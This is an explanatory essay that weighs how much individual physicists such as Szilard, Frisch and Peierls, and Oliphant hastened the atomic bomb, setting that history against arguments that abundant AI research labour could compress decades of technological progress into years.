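# How much did individual scientists contribute to transformative technologies, and what does that imply about faster research?

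## What is the argument from single scientists to faster research?

The argument from single scientists to faster research appears in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) and starts from the history of the atomic bomb. On this view, a small number of physicists changed the twentieth century largely by thinking. They saw that a new kind of weapon was possible, worked out how someone might build it, and persuaded governments to pay for it. If AI systems could do much more of this kind of thinking, and do it much faster, the world might go through several changes of that size within a few years, and some might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

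Written out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. A few people's thinking brought nuclear weapons nearer.
2. AI may supply far more thinking than human researchers do, and do it far faster.
3. Leaps comparable to the bomb could then come in quick succession.
4. Some of those leaps would be dangerous.

*Cognitive labour* is the thinking part of research, which includes reading, theorising, designing, calculating and writing code, whether a person or a machine does it. It includes routine calculation as well as new theories, but not building a factory or waiting for cells to grow.

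### The physics behind the example

Fission is the splitting of an atom's nucleus when it is struck by a neutron, an uncharged particle found in nuclei. Each split releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. If every fission caused two more, about eighty rounds would split all the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb those rounds take around a millionth of a second. Substances that can sustain such a reaction are called fissile, and the two that mattered in the 1940s were uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is hard to separate from the rest because the two kinds are chemically identical. Plutonium forms in a nuclear reactor when the common kind of uranium absorbs neutrons. Even pure fissile material will not explode in a small lump, because too many neutrons escape through the surface before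 they hit a nucleus. The smallest amount that can sustain the reaction is called the critical mass, and it depends on the lump's shape, density and surroundings. A bomb keeps its material below the critical mass until it is used, then drives the pieces together or squeezes them very fast.

### Who holds which step

The philosopher Toby Ord comes closest to defending the claim about the bomb. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) judges that individuals may have shifted the date of a working weapon "by up to a year or more". He lists sixteen people who had large effects on how the bomb came about or on how governments used it. The list is broader than the argument needs, because it also includes people who were not physicists, such as an army administrator, two presidents and a prime minister. It also includes two men who passed secrets to the Soviet Union, and two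 officials, Lyman Briggs and Vannevar Bush, who are listed because they delayed the American programme. Ord calls the list subjective and admits that it favours people whose actions were easy to observe. He argues that individuals mattered, but this doesn't quite establish that their thinking did.

A simpler, more widely circulated version centres on Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who conceived of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and later got Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about the danger of a German bomb. According to the magazine Physics World, that letter "eventually led to" the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the bomb. Katja Grace examined the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that the letter alerted Roosevelt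 and led to an advisory committee, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

Other readers of the same history doubt that any individual mattered much. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, concludes that the bomb was inevitable, citing the many scientists in Germany, France, Russia, Japan, Britain and the United States who independently saw that a bomb might be possible once they knew of fission. That may well be right, but the bomb could still have arrived in 1950 instead of 1945, and the difference would have mattered a great deal to the people alive at the time.

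The claim that AI will supply a vast amount of cognitive labour has more defenders, though their estimates of its speed differ by orders of magnitude. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of a system more able than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* gives a similar range and adds that an operator could run fewer automated researchers at a higher speed. If there were only a million, each might work at about 100 times human speed, compared with about five times for a larger number.

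Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) against building superhuman AI at all, give a much higher figure. In the book's companion page *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they note that transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor operations in sequence to match each firing of a neuron, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person. This argument concerns what existing hardware permits in principle. It gives no date and no reason to expect the first capable systems to come near that limit.

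In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, argue from growth rates. They define "AI research effort" as the number of remote human researchers it would take to match what all running AI systems contribute to research. They estimate that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends mean that the number of AI researchers the world can run grows about 25-fold a year, or by 2,400%. That is about 600 times the growth rate of human research effort, which is about 4% a year.

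That ratio compares rates of growth, not amounts of work. A workforce that starts near zero can multiply by 25 every year and still add little for some time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore base their case on the years after AI effort matches human effort, which they think will probably happen within two decades.

From there they argue that leaps would follow quickly, and they think a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not. They imagine everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 squeezed into ten years. On that timeline, about 200 days separate the discovery of fission from the first test of a bomb, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. This reasoning rests on the total quantity of research effort rather than on lone geniuses, so the calculation would be the same even if historians showed that Szilard and Fermi had made no difference.

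Amodei argues that research could go faster partly because so few people make the major discoveries in biology, where he once worked. He suggests that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which he takes as a sign of skill rather than lucky search. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He also thinks most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so many researchers could pursue them at once. He therefore guesses that powerful AI could increase the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold.

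Of the writers discussed here, Amodei comes closest to endorsing the whole argument, but his inference has a gap. A person who makes three great discoveries may be unusually clever, and she may also have a better laboratory than her rivals, or a reputation that attracts money and good students. Extra cognitive labour would supply only the cleverness. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and that experiments on cells and animals cannot be rushed.

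Faster discovery also does not imply discoveries as large as the atomic bomb. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, a page from AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely course of AI, attributes the bomb's sudden power to a natural gap between the energy released by chemical reactions and by nuclear ones. The page finds no obvious counterpart to that gap in the development of AI. The same caution applies to what AI might discover, because more thinkers may find such a gap sooner but cannot create one that does not exist in nature.

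Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, described his country of geniuses as possibly the most serious national security threat in a century. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) includes biological agents and weapons systems among the things such machines might produce. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, and nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's. They also worry that technology might speed up tenfold while people do not, which would be like living through the last century awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Forethought's summary of their paper lists "new miracle drugs and new bioweapons" together, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that a faster world would be worse overall.

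Yudkowsky and Soares also tell Szilard's story, but the lessons they draw from it don't depend on his having made the bomb come any sooner. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, they recount how Enrico Fermi dismissed the chain reaction with the word "Nuts!" and, when pressed, put its chances at 10%. They conclude that someone can sometimes see a drastic technology coming before everybody else does, and that even a renowned expert's first reaction may be badly wrong. They explicitly reject the idea that we should worry about every remote possibility that could kill us.

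### What it means to contribute

When people say that a scientist contributed to the atomic bomb, they may mean that she was the first to have a crucial idea, that the bomb would never have been built without her, or that it was built earlier because of her.

A scientist can make a technology arrive sooner without being the first to discover it or the only person who could have. Suppose that Anna, a chemist, works out how to make unbreakable glass in 1950 but leaves the recipe in a drawer, so nobody benefits from it. Ben, who has never heard of Anna, discovers it in 1955, and a factory begins production. Without Ben, Clara would have found the recipe in 1957. Ben therefore gave the world the glass two years early.

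The AI argument is about how soon things happen. A person's *counterfactual contribution* is the number of years later that something would have happened without that person. Ben's contribution is two years and Anna's is zero.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed much the same standard in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (Häggström, 2014), he describes a discovery as an act that moves the arrival of information to an earlier time. Its value is then the value of having the information sooner, which may be small if nobody has a use for it yet. The number of years gained therefore measures influence directly but importance only indirectly. Getting a theorem in pure mathematics two years earlier may matter to almost no one, while getting a weapon one year earlier in wartime could decide whether anyone uses it in that war.

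Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, defends the standard but points out an odd consequence. Two of his friends proved a well-known statement called Parisi's conjecture, and another group announced a different proof the same day. He supposes, purely for illustration, that the proof would have taken ten more years if neither group had found it. Removing only one group would not change the date, so by this standard each group contributed nothing, even though removing both would delay the proof by a decade. Individual contributions in this sense do not add up to the combined contribution, so a field could depend heavily on its members' thinking even if no single member changed the date of any result.

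The two proofs are an example of a *multiple*, a discovery or invention that two or more people or groups make independently. The neutron chain reaction is another. Ord notes that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of it in 1934, without knowing of Szilard's idea. A *singleton* is a discovery with only one known discoverer. Others may have been close, because rivals who were a month away from a result usually stop once it is in print, and only one name is recorded. Others may also have made the discovery without anyone knowing. If nobody ever opens Anna's drawer, Ben's glass will look like a singleton too. Neither label shows how much sooner a discovery came because of one person. Two people may find the same thing twenty years apart, and the first may have made it available twenty years sooner.

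### What the argument depends on

The history of single scientists concerns what happens, or would have happened, when one thinker is missing. AI would add thinkers, perhaps by the million, and an addition need not be a loss in reverse. A third group proving Parisi's conjecture on that same day would have changed nothing. A group that took the problem up ten years earlier might have changed a good deal. Whether the argument works therefore turns on several questions of fact:

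- By how much did particular people bring the atomic bomb forward, and did they do it by thinking, or by persuading, organising and spying?
- How much of the work was research, and how much was construction that no theorist could have hurried?
- How often do discoveries have more than one discoverer, and how long would the world have waited for the next one?
- When a field loses a leading scientist, does it slow down?
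- If cognitive labour multiplies while experiments, equipment and human decisions keep their old pace, how much faster does research go?
- What has AI added to research so far, and how large a speed-up do forecasters expect?
- How often does nature hold anything like the jump from chemical to nuclear energy, and would defences arrive as quickly as the weapons?

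## How much did the atomic bomb depend on a few scientists?

Ten years passed between the discovery of the neutron in 1932 and the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. In that time, physicists came up with the about half a dozen ideas they needed before anyone could plan a bomb. For most of these ideas, the record shows who had the idea first, who else was close and how long the nearest rival took, so we can roughly guess how much sooner each one came because of a particular person.

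### The chain reaction, 1932–1934

James Chadwick identified the neutron in Cambridge. A few weeks earlier, Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot in Paris had recorded its effects but attributed them to gamma rays. Their measurements were in print, so another physicist would probably have recognised the particle within a year if Chadwick had not. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them, and physicists could now fire them into the nuclei of even the heaviest atoms.

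Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in September 1933. In *Reminiscences* (1968), a transcript of tapes from around 1960, he recalled reading that Ernest Rutherford, Britain's foremost nuclear physicist, had called talk of industrial atomic energy "moonshine". He was crossing a London street when he realized that Rutherford would be wrong if some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed. He knew what this could mean in a war because he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities.

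Szilard did not know of any element that could sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium, because published figures implied that its nucleus was heavy enough to fall apart, but the figure for the mass of helium was wrong and beryllium is stable. The patent applications he filed from March 1934 nevertheless set out the general theory of a chain reaction, including the idea of a critical mass, and one passage named uranium and thorium among the elements that might break up. But he expected a nucleus to throw off a neutron or two, not to split into large pieces.

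Szilard wanted to test all ninety-two elements, and he asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to pay for the work. Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, whether the £2,000 would have led to the discovery of fission several years earlier. He didn't know, but he gave reasons for doubt: Szilard was starting a long way from uranium in the periodic table, and he was better at ideas than at experiments. Wellerstein also doesn't think the physicists who ignored Szilard were fools. Szilard's patent depended on a nuclear process that nobody in 1934 knew to exist, and no experiment supported it.

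Szilard assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, which sealed it in 1936. He later said he wanted to keep the idea from becoming public, but Wellerstein thinks he mainly hoped officials would take an interest and pay for research. By late 1938 he had given up. On 21 December, the same month that two chemists in Berlin discovered fission, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. On 26 January 1939 he sent a telegram cancelling the letter.

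Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction did not by itself bring the bomb any nearer. Ord recounts that Lev Landau had the idea independently in 1934, and that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week of the news of fission. Szilard was more than five years ahead of the last three, but nobody could use the idea during that time. His head start did leave him somewhat prepared, which helped him act quickly in 1939.

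### The discovery that physicists missed, 1934–1938

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and found new kinds of radioactivity. They had split uranium atoms but believed they had made elements heavier than uranium, and Fermi won the 1938 Nobel Prize partly for this supposed discovery. Ida Noddack, a German chemist, suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might have broken into large fragments. She offered no proof, and Ord notes that her paper had little influence.

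The mistake lasted four years. Wellerstein explained to Grace that physicists expected a neutron to knock out a proton or a neutron, and that a nucleus splitting apart was far from anything they had seen. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann corrected the mistake through chemistry. In December 1938 they found that uranium exposed to neutrons contained barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Hahn told Lise Meitner, a physicist who had fled Germany for Sweden, and within weeks she and her nephew Otto Frisch had worked out the basic theory.

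Others were close by then. In Paris, Irène Curie and Pavle Savić had reported a product of irradiated uranium that behaved like lanthanum, barium's neighbour in the periodic table. Someone else would probably have solved the puzzle within two years, so Hahn and Strassmann perhaps brought the discovery of fission forward by between a few months and two years. This is a guess, and it could easily be wrong, because competent laboratories around the world had missed the answer for the previous four years, however obvious it looks now.

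The discovery of fission is the step towards the bomb that best supports the view that a shortage of thinking can hold up a technology. Fermi had the uranium, the neutrons and the fragments in 1934, and interpreting them didn't require a factory. But it's less clear that more thinking of the same sort would have helped. More physicists who shared Fermi's assumption could have made the same mistake, while one chemist with the patience to test Noddack's suggestion might have settled the matter in a few months.

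Discovering fission in 1934 would not have led to a bomb by 1941 either. Governments paid for bomb research because they were at war or expected to be, and in 1934 they were not. An early discovery could also have helped Germany build a bomb before Britain or the United States. Istvan Hargittai, in *Leo Szilard* (2023), reports that Szilard was later glad for that reason that he had not begun his search in Britain.

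### Counting neutrons, 1939

A chain reaction needs each fission to release more than one neutron on average. In January 1939 nobody knew whether it did. Measuring this was awkward because an experimenter has to use many neutrons to cause a few fissions, then detect the few new neutrons among them. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), finds that only two places were attempting the measurement, Joliot's laboratory in Paris and Columbia University in New York, although each believed that laboratories everywhere were doing the same.

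Szilard's earlier work helped him detect the neutrons from fission. In 1934 he and a colleague at a London hospital had found that radium makes beryllium give off slow neutrons. Fission neutrons are fast, so with a radium and beryllium source he could tell the two apart. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend, rented a gram of radium, and had a block of beryllium sent from Oxford. On 3 March 1939, he and the physicist Walter Zinn detected the fission neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi, who had come to Columbia after leaving fascist Italy, was running a different experiment in the same department. His source gave off fast neutrons, and the experiment did not work well until he borrowed Szilard's source.

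In Paris, Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski independently got the same answer and published it in mid-March. In April they estimated between three and four neutrons per fission, while the Columbia groups estimated about two. The true figure is about 2.5. If the researchers in one city had not done the work, those in the other would still have supplied the result within weeks. Without both, it might have taken much longer, since nobody else was trying.

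Just before these experiments, Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to warn Fermi that work on chain reactions ought to stay secret. Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When the two men went to ask Fermi why, he said the possibility of a chain reaction was remote. Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it, and compared it to a doctor's warning about pneumonia.

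Szilard gives no date for this exchange, but other events place it in late January or the first two days of February 1939. He learned of fission early in January and was then ill for a week or more. By the time he recovered, Fermi had spoken about chain reactions at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard wrote to Joliot after the exchange, in a letter dated 2 February. The exchange therefore came more than five years after Szilard's idea and about a month before the measurement. Fermi had already thought of the same idea himself, so he was not dismissing it as strange. He was guessing the result of an experiment that nobody had done, and by mid-March his own data had shown that he was too pessimistic about the neutrons.

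### The reactor, 1939–1942

Neutrons from fission are too fast to cause further fission efficiently in natural uranium, so a reactor that uses it needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many. Fermi, Szilard and their colleague Herbert Anderson believed that ordinary water would do until George Placzek, a physicist from Cornell, visited and explained why it wouldn't.

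In July 1939 Szilard turned to graphite, and his calculations looked promising. He and Fermi each realised that an even mixture of uranium and graphite was inefficient, and each considered layers instead. A few days later Szilard thought of a better arrangement, a lattice of uranium lumps spaced through the graphite. He was only days ahead of others at Columbia, and Fermi would very likely have reached the lattice too. Physicists in other countries took much longer. Ord reports that German physicists mostly used layers and first tried a lattice in February 1945, and that Soviet physicists considered only even mixtures until spies corrected them in 1943.

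The next months at Columbia suggest that money and materials were scarcer than ideas. Szilard wanted to begin at once. George Pegram, the head of the physics department, replied that little could happen before the autumn, since it was summer and Fermi was away. Union Carbide refused to lend about $2,000 worth of graphite. An official committee promised money in October, but it did not arrive until the following spring. Szilard says that between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940, no experiment in the United States was aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium. He spent the time on more detailed calculations. More scientists like him would have produced more calculations, but the graphite would still not have arrived until the spring.

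Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it was very low. Fermi then led the design of the reactor that first sustained a chain reaction, in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History credits the reactor's success partly to Szilard's lattice and partly to work with graphite suppliers to identify and reduce boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons. A German group had shown a net gain of neutrons in April 1942, about three months before the Americans did, but it never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

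### A bomb that someone could build, 1940

Through 1939 even the best-informed physicists, including Joliot's team, Bohr and Fermi, thought a bomb was unlikely for many years, if ever. Weart points out that they were right about the bomb they had in mind, which would have used tons of natural uranium. Nobody had seriously considered separating a useful amount of uranium-235.

In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Germany working in Britain, estimated the critical mass of separated uranium-235 and found it small enough that a determined government might produce it. Instead of publishing, they sent the British government a secret memorandum, which started the British programme. They had some advantages. Niels Bohr and John Wheeler had shown in 1939 that uranium-235 was the part of natural uranium that split readily. Frisch had helped to explain fission, and Peierls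 had heard of the chain reaction from Landau years before.

According to Ord, the American programme did not consider the approach for two years, until the British told them about it, and the German programme apparently never did. Only the Soviet team definitely worked it out for itself. This counts against Frisch's later claim that "the idea was reasonably obvious" and that some German scientists had very probably had it too. Two people working on paper changed what a government believed to be possible, with an idea that the better-funded United States had missed. If any single piece of theory brought the bomb forward by a year, it was probably this one.

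The other route to a bomb, through plutonium, depended much less on one person. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, worked out that a reactor should turn common uranium into a new element that might undergo fission. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of it. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley had produced the element that comes just before plutonium in the process, but did not connect it with fission. German scientists had the idea by July 1940 and British ones by early 1941, so Turner was perhaps two months ahead of anyone else.

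### Did Einstein's letter start the project?

The physicists needed funding to turn the idea of a bomb into a weapon, and they spent much of 1939 looking for it. In March, Fermi described the possibilities to a Navy committee, but nothing came of it. In July, Szilard asked the Navy for research money, and an adviser told him that the Navy had almost no way to support such work.

The letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed began as a plan to write to Belgium. Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Eugene Wigner worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, and they remembered that Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians. Einstein had not heard of the chain reaction, but he understood at once and offered to write to a Belgian minister. Alexander Sachs, an economist with contacts in the government, advised Szilard to go straight to Roosevelt instead. Szilard drafted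 a letter and Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939, but Sachs did not deliver it until October.

Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, an Army colonel told the physicists that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner answered that, if so, the Army could perhaps manage with a smaller budget, and the colonel let them have $2,000 for graphite. The sum later rose to $6,000.

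Wellerstein told Grace that this did not start the Manhattan Project. The committee's job was to finance experiments on whether reactors or bombs were feasible for the current war, and by about 1941 the American view was that reactors were probably worth the effort and bombs probably weren't. He suspects that without the letter some other body would have taken up the subject. The Naval Research Laboratory was already looking into it, and in 1940 Vannevar Bush's new defence research committee took over the work. He doubts that the date of the bomb would have changed much.

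Ord gives Szilard more credit, for playing the largest role in getting the American government involved. Both may be right, since the government's involvement was small at first. By Ord's own figures, the programme spent $15 million in the three years after the letter and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after that. The letter might still have saved a few months. It led to funding for the graphite that Fermi measured in 1940, and Wellerstein allows that the committee may have kept some scientists on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work.

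The large increase came from Britain. In 1941 the committee that had taken up Frisch and Peierls's work, known as MAUD, concluded that a bomb was too hard for Britain to build but might not be very hard for the United States. It sent its report to Washington, where Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to learn why nobody had replied. When he found out, he took the findings directly to Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, and they pressed the case together. Szilard said after the war that if Congress created a medal for "meddling foreigners", Oliphant should be the first to receive it.

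Bush's part is harder to judge. Ord lists him among those who held the American programme back, while Wellerstein calls him probably the most important single person in getting the Manhattan Project started. They seem to be describing different years. Bush was unconvinced until the British results reached him. He then took control of fission research from Briggs's committee and pushed it towards production.

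Oliphant's visit looks like the clearest case of one person changing when the bomb was ready. The report had already lain unread for months, and Briggs showed no sign of circulating it. But the British had good reason to ask again, and someone else could have made the trip. Without the visit, a delay of three months to a year seems plausible, and half a year would have moved the first test from July 1945 into 1946. Oliphant was passing on the work of Frisch, Peierls and their colleagues, not a discovery of his own.

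### The secrecy campaign and German graphite

Szilard also tried to slow other people down. As early as 1935, he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British colleagues found the idea alien and suspected him of wanting to make money from his patents.

Szilard tried again in 1939. On 2 February he wrote to Joliot that physicists might need to hold back results on neutrons from fission, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the plan, and they published. By the end of March Szilard had the support of the Columbia physicists, a group in Washington and leading British physicists, and Bohr, though sceptical, had agreed to go along. Joliot, in Paris,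 was asked by cable to join them.

Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and feared losing priority and funding for nuclear power. He had also seen a press report suggesting that the Americans had already published the key result. In fact, the Washington group had found a different, harmless kind of neutron, which appears some seconds after fission. According to Weart, the next French paper, on 22 April, convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real prospect. Scientists in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union wrote to their governments.

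Szilard had more success keeping research secret in 1940. He held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded Turner to hold back his on plutonium. He also asked Fermi not to publish the measurement of carbon. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side and the figure stayed secret. In June, without any order from the government, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee to which American journals sent their papers on fission before printing them.

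The measurement of carbon may have mattered most. German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and gave up on graphite. They relied instead on heavy water, a rare form of water, and never had enough of it. Weart thinks the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published his measurement.

There are reasons to be cautious about this. Ord notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate figure for graphite in 1940 in the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. They might have overlooked Fermi's as well, although a paper by a Nobel laureate would have been harder to miss. Secrecy also hurt the Allies, since the British had misjudged graphite too and needed the Americans to correct them. The Germans had the idea in Turner's paper within about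 two months, so withholding the paper cannot have delayed them much.

According to MIRI, Grace's 2015 study also found mixed results from the rest of Szilard's efforts, though MIRI noted that nobody had separately vetted the study's conclusions. Grace credits Szilard with several important correct predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. But she finds that his patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. She thinks the secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project on average across the ways events could have gone, but may have made little difference to what actually happened, because the German programme fell far behind for other reasons.

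### How many years did each person gain?

The years in the table are estimates based on the intervals between rivals and on judgements about what those rivals would have done. The last column shows how reliable each one is. Adding them up would be misleading, because time saved at one step was often lost at the next. If Szilard had found his lattice in March 1939 instead of July, he would have waited longer for graphite. Ord's judgement that individuals may have shifted the bomb by a year or more therefore seems possible, but it depends mainly on the rows for the 1940 memorandum and Oliphant's visit.

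| Step | Person | Nearest rival | Years plausibly brought forward (estimate) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron identified, 1932 | Chadwick | Curie and Joliot, who had seen its effects weeks earlier | Less than 1 | Medium |
| Idea of a chain reaction, 1933 | Szilard | Landau, 1934; Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer, early 1939 | About 0 | High |
| Fission produced but not recognised, 1934 | Fermi's team | Noddack, who suggested it without proof | Up to 4 years lost | Medium |
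| Fission recognised, 1938–39 | Hahn and Strassmann; Meitner and Frisch | Curie and Savić | 0.25 to 2 | Low |
| Neutrons from fission measured, March 1939 | Joliot, Halban and Kowarski; Szilard and Zinn; Fermi's group | Each other, within weeks | Less than 0.1 for any one group | High |
| Lattice for a graphite reactor, July 1939 | Szilard | Fermi, days behind; German and Soviet physicists, years behind | Less than 0.25 | Medium |
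| Einstein's letter, 1939 | Szilard, with Wigner, Einstein and Sachs | Naval Research Laboratory; Bush's committee, 1940 | 0 to 0.5 | Medium |
| Feasible uranium-235 bomb, 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | Soviet physicists | 0.5 to 2 | Low |
| Idea of using plutonium, 1940 | Turner | German scientists, about two months later | Less than 0.25 | Medium |
| British findings pressed on the Americans, 1941 | Oliphant, then Lawrence and Bush | Another British envoy | 0.25 to 1 | Low |
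| First working reactor, December 1942 | Fermi, with Szilard and others | German group, which never finished one | 0 to 1 | Low |

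## How much of the bomb was research and how much was industry?

By the end of 1945, the United States had spent about $1.9 billion on the atomic bomb, most of it on factories. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Army built plants to separate uranium-235, took 63% of the money. Hanford in Washington state, where three reactors made plutonium, took 21%. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the weapons, took 4%, and research elsewhere took about another 4%. Wellerstein (2013), who sets out these figures in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, writes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of research. Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone.

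### What the money bought

Separating uranium was expensive because the two kinds differ only slightly in weight, so every method has to repeat a tiny gain many times. At K-25, the largest Oak Ridge plant, pumps pushed a uranium gas through metal membranes with millions of tiny holes. The lighter molecules got through slightly more often, so the gas was passed through 2,892 tanks in turn. Another plant, Y-12, used magnets to bend streams of charged uranium atoms, which separated them because the lighter atoms bend more. In 1940 a single laboratory instrument that worked this way would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of the lighter kind. Engineers built many larger versions, and because copper was scarce, they wound the magnets with more than 12,000 tons of silver borrowed from the Treasury.

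Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, finds that the workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, with at most a couple of thousand at Los Alamos and neighbouring sites. The total number who worked on the project was higher than the peak because turnover was high, with about a fifth of Hanford's construction workers leaving every month. Wellerstein estimates that around 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, or one American in every 250. By the end of 1946 the contractors had made about 610,000 hires, though some people may have been hired twice.

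These budget shares are a poor guide to how much the thinking mattered. Frisch and Peierls apparently wrote their memorandum on the uranium bomb in a few days, and it cost almost nothing. A good deal of thinking also went on inside the factories, where it was recorded as construction. The K-25 membranes were so hard to make that no gas entered the plant until January 1945. Wellerstein considers the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering harder than the physics, and the government kept that work secret when it published an account of the physics in August 1945. The bomb therefore took far more thinking than 8% of the budget would suggest, but much of it was done by industrial engineers whom few people have heard of.

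### Ideas, decisions and construction

President Roosevelt committed the country to building the bomb in stages. On 9 October 1941 he told Vannevar Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but to go no further than research. On 19 January 1942 he returned Bush's next report with a handwritten "OK". In June he approved pilot plants, which are small trial factories, and gave the Army the job of building them. That November the officials in charge decided to skip the pilot stage for the main plants, and on 28 December 1942 Roosevelt approved full-scale production. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* calls this last approval "almost inevitable" after the earlier ones, so there may not have been a single moment of decision.

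The dates in the table come mainly from *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the department's official history. The lengths are rounded, and the last column is a judgement about what mainly delayed the work.

| Interval | Dates | Months | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission to the British report that a bomb was feasible | December 1938 to July 1941 | 31 | Ideas and measurements, and money for experiments |
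| British report to approval of full-scale plants | July 1941 to December 1942 | 17 | Decisions, while research continued |
| Approval to the first plutonium at Los Alamos from Hanford | December 1942 to February 1945 | 25 | Construction and starting up |
| First Hanford plutonium to the test in New Mexico | February to 16 July 1945 | 5 | Making enough plutonium and finishing the design |

Bush and his deputy James Conant had a copy of the British report by 14 July 1941, according to Gosling. This weakens the case for Mark Oliphant's influence, because Bush, who would take the matter to Roosevelt, had already seen the findings when Oliphant flew to America in late August. Oliphant may still have sped things up by winning over Ernest Lawrence, but half a year now seems a high estimate of the time his visit saved.

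The Army began building Y-12 in February 1943, the first Hanford reactor in August and K-25 in September. The Army project's monthly spending rose from $24,000 in September 1942 to $111 million in August 1944, according to figures from an earlier official history that the historian Stan Norris gives in a comment beneath Wellerstein's article.

The date of the uranium bomb depended on how quickly factories could enrich uranium. A small reactor at Oak Ridge produced some plutonium in November 1943, and Y-12 sent its first 200 grams of uranium-235 to Los Alamos in February 1944. Both amounts were useful for experiments but far too small for a weapon. By mid-August 1945, Oak Ridge had made only about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium, enough for the one bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima. Los Alamos was so sure of the bomb's design that nobody tested it first.

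The plutonium bomb also depended on solving a research problem. Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun, but plutonium from a reactor starts reacting before the pieces can meet and blows itself apart with little effect. In July 1944 the laboratory abandoned the gun and reorganised around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. The July 1945 test was meant to find out whether implosion worked. If it had failed, the United States would have had one uranium bomb that August and perhaps two or three more by the end of the year.

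New ideas could also make the factories more productive. The physicist Philip Abelson had been working since 1940 on thermal diffusion, which separates uranium by heating one side of a column of liquid and cooling the other. The government's uranium committee briefly considered it that year and decided it wasn't worth pursuing. In April 1944, Oppenheimer finally told General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, how far Abelson had got. Groves ordered a plant in June, and by March 1945 it was supplying slightly enriched uranium to the other plants. Abelson had already worked out the method, so the uranium bomb might have been ready some months sooner if Groves had heard about it a year earlier.

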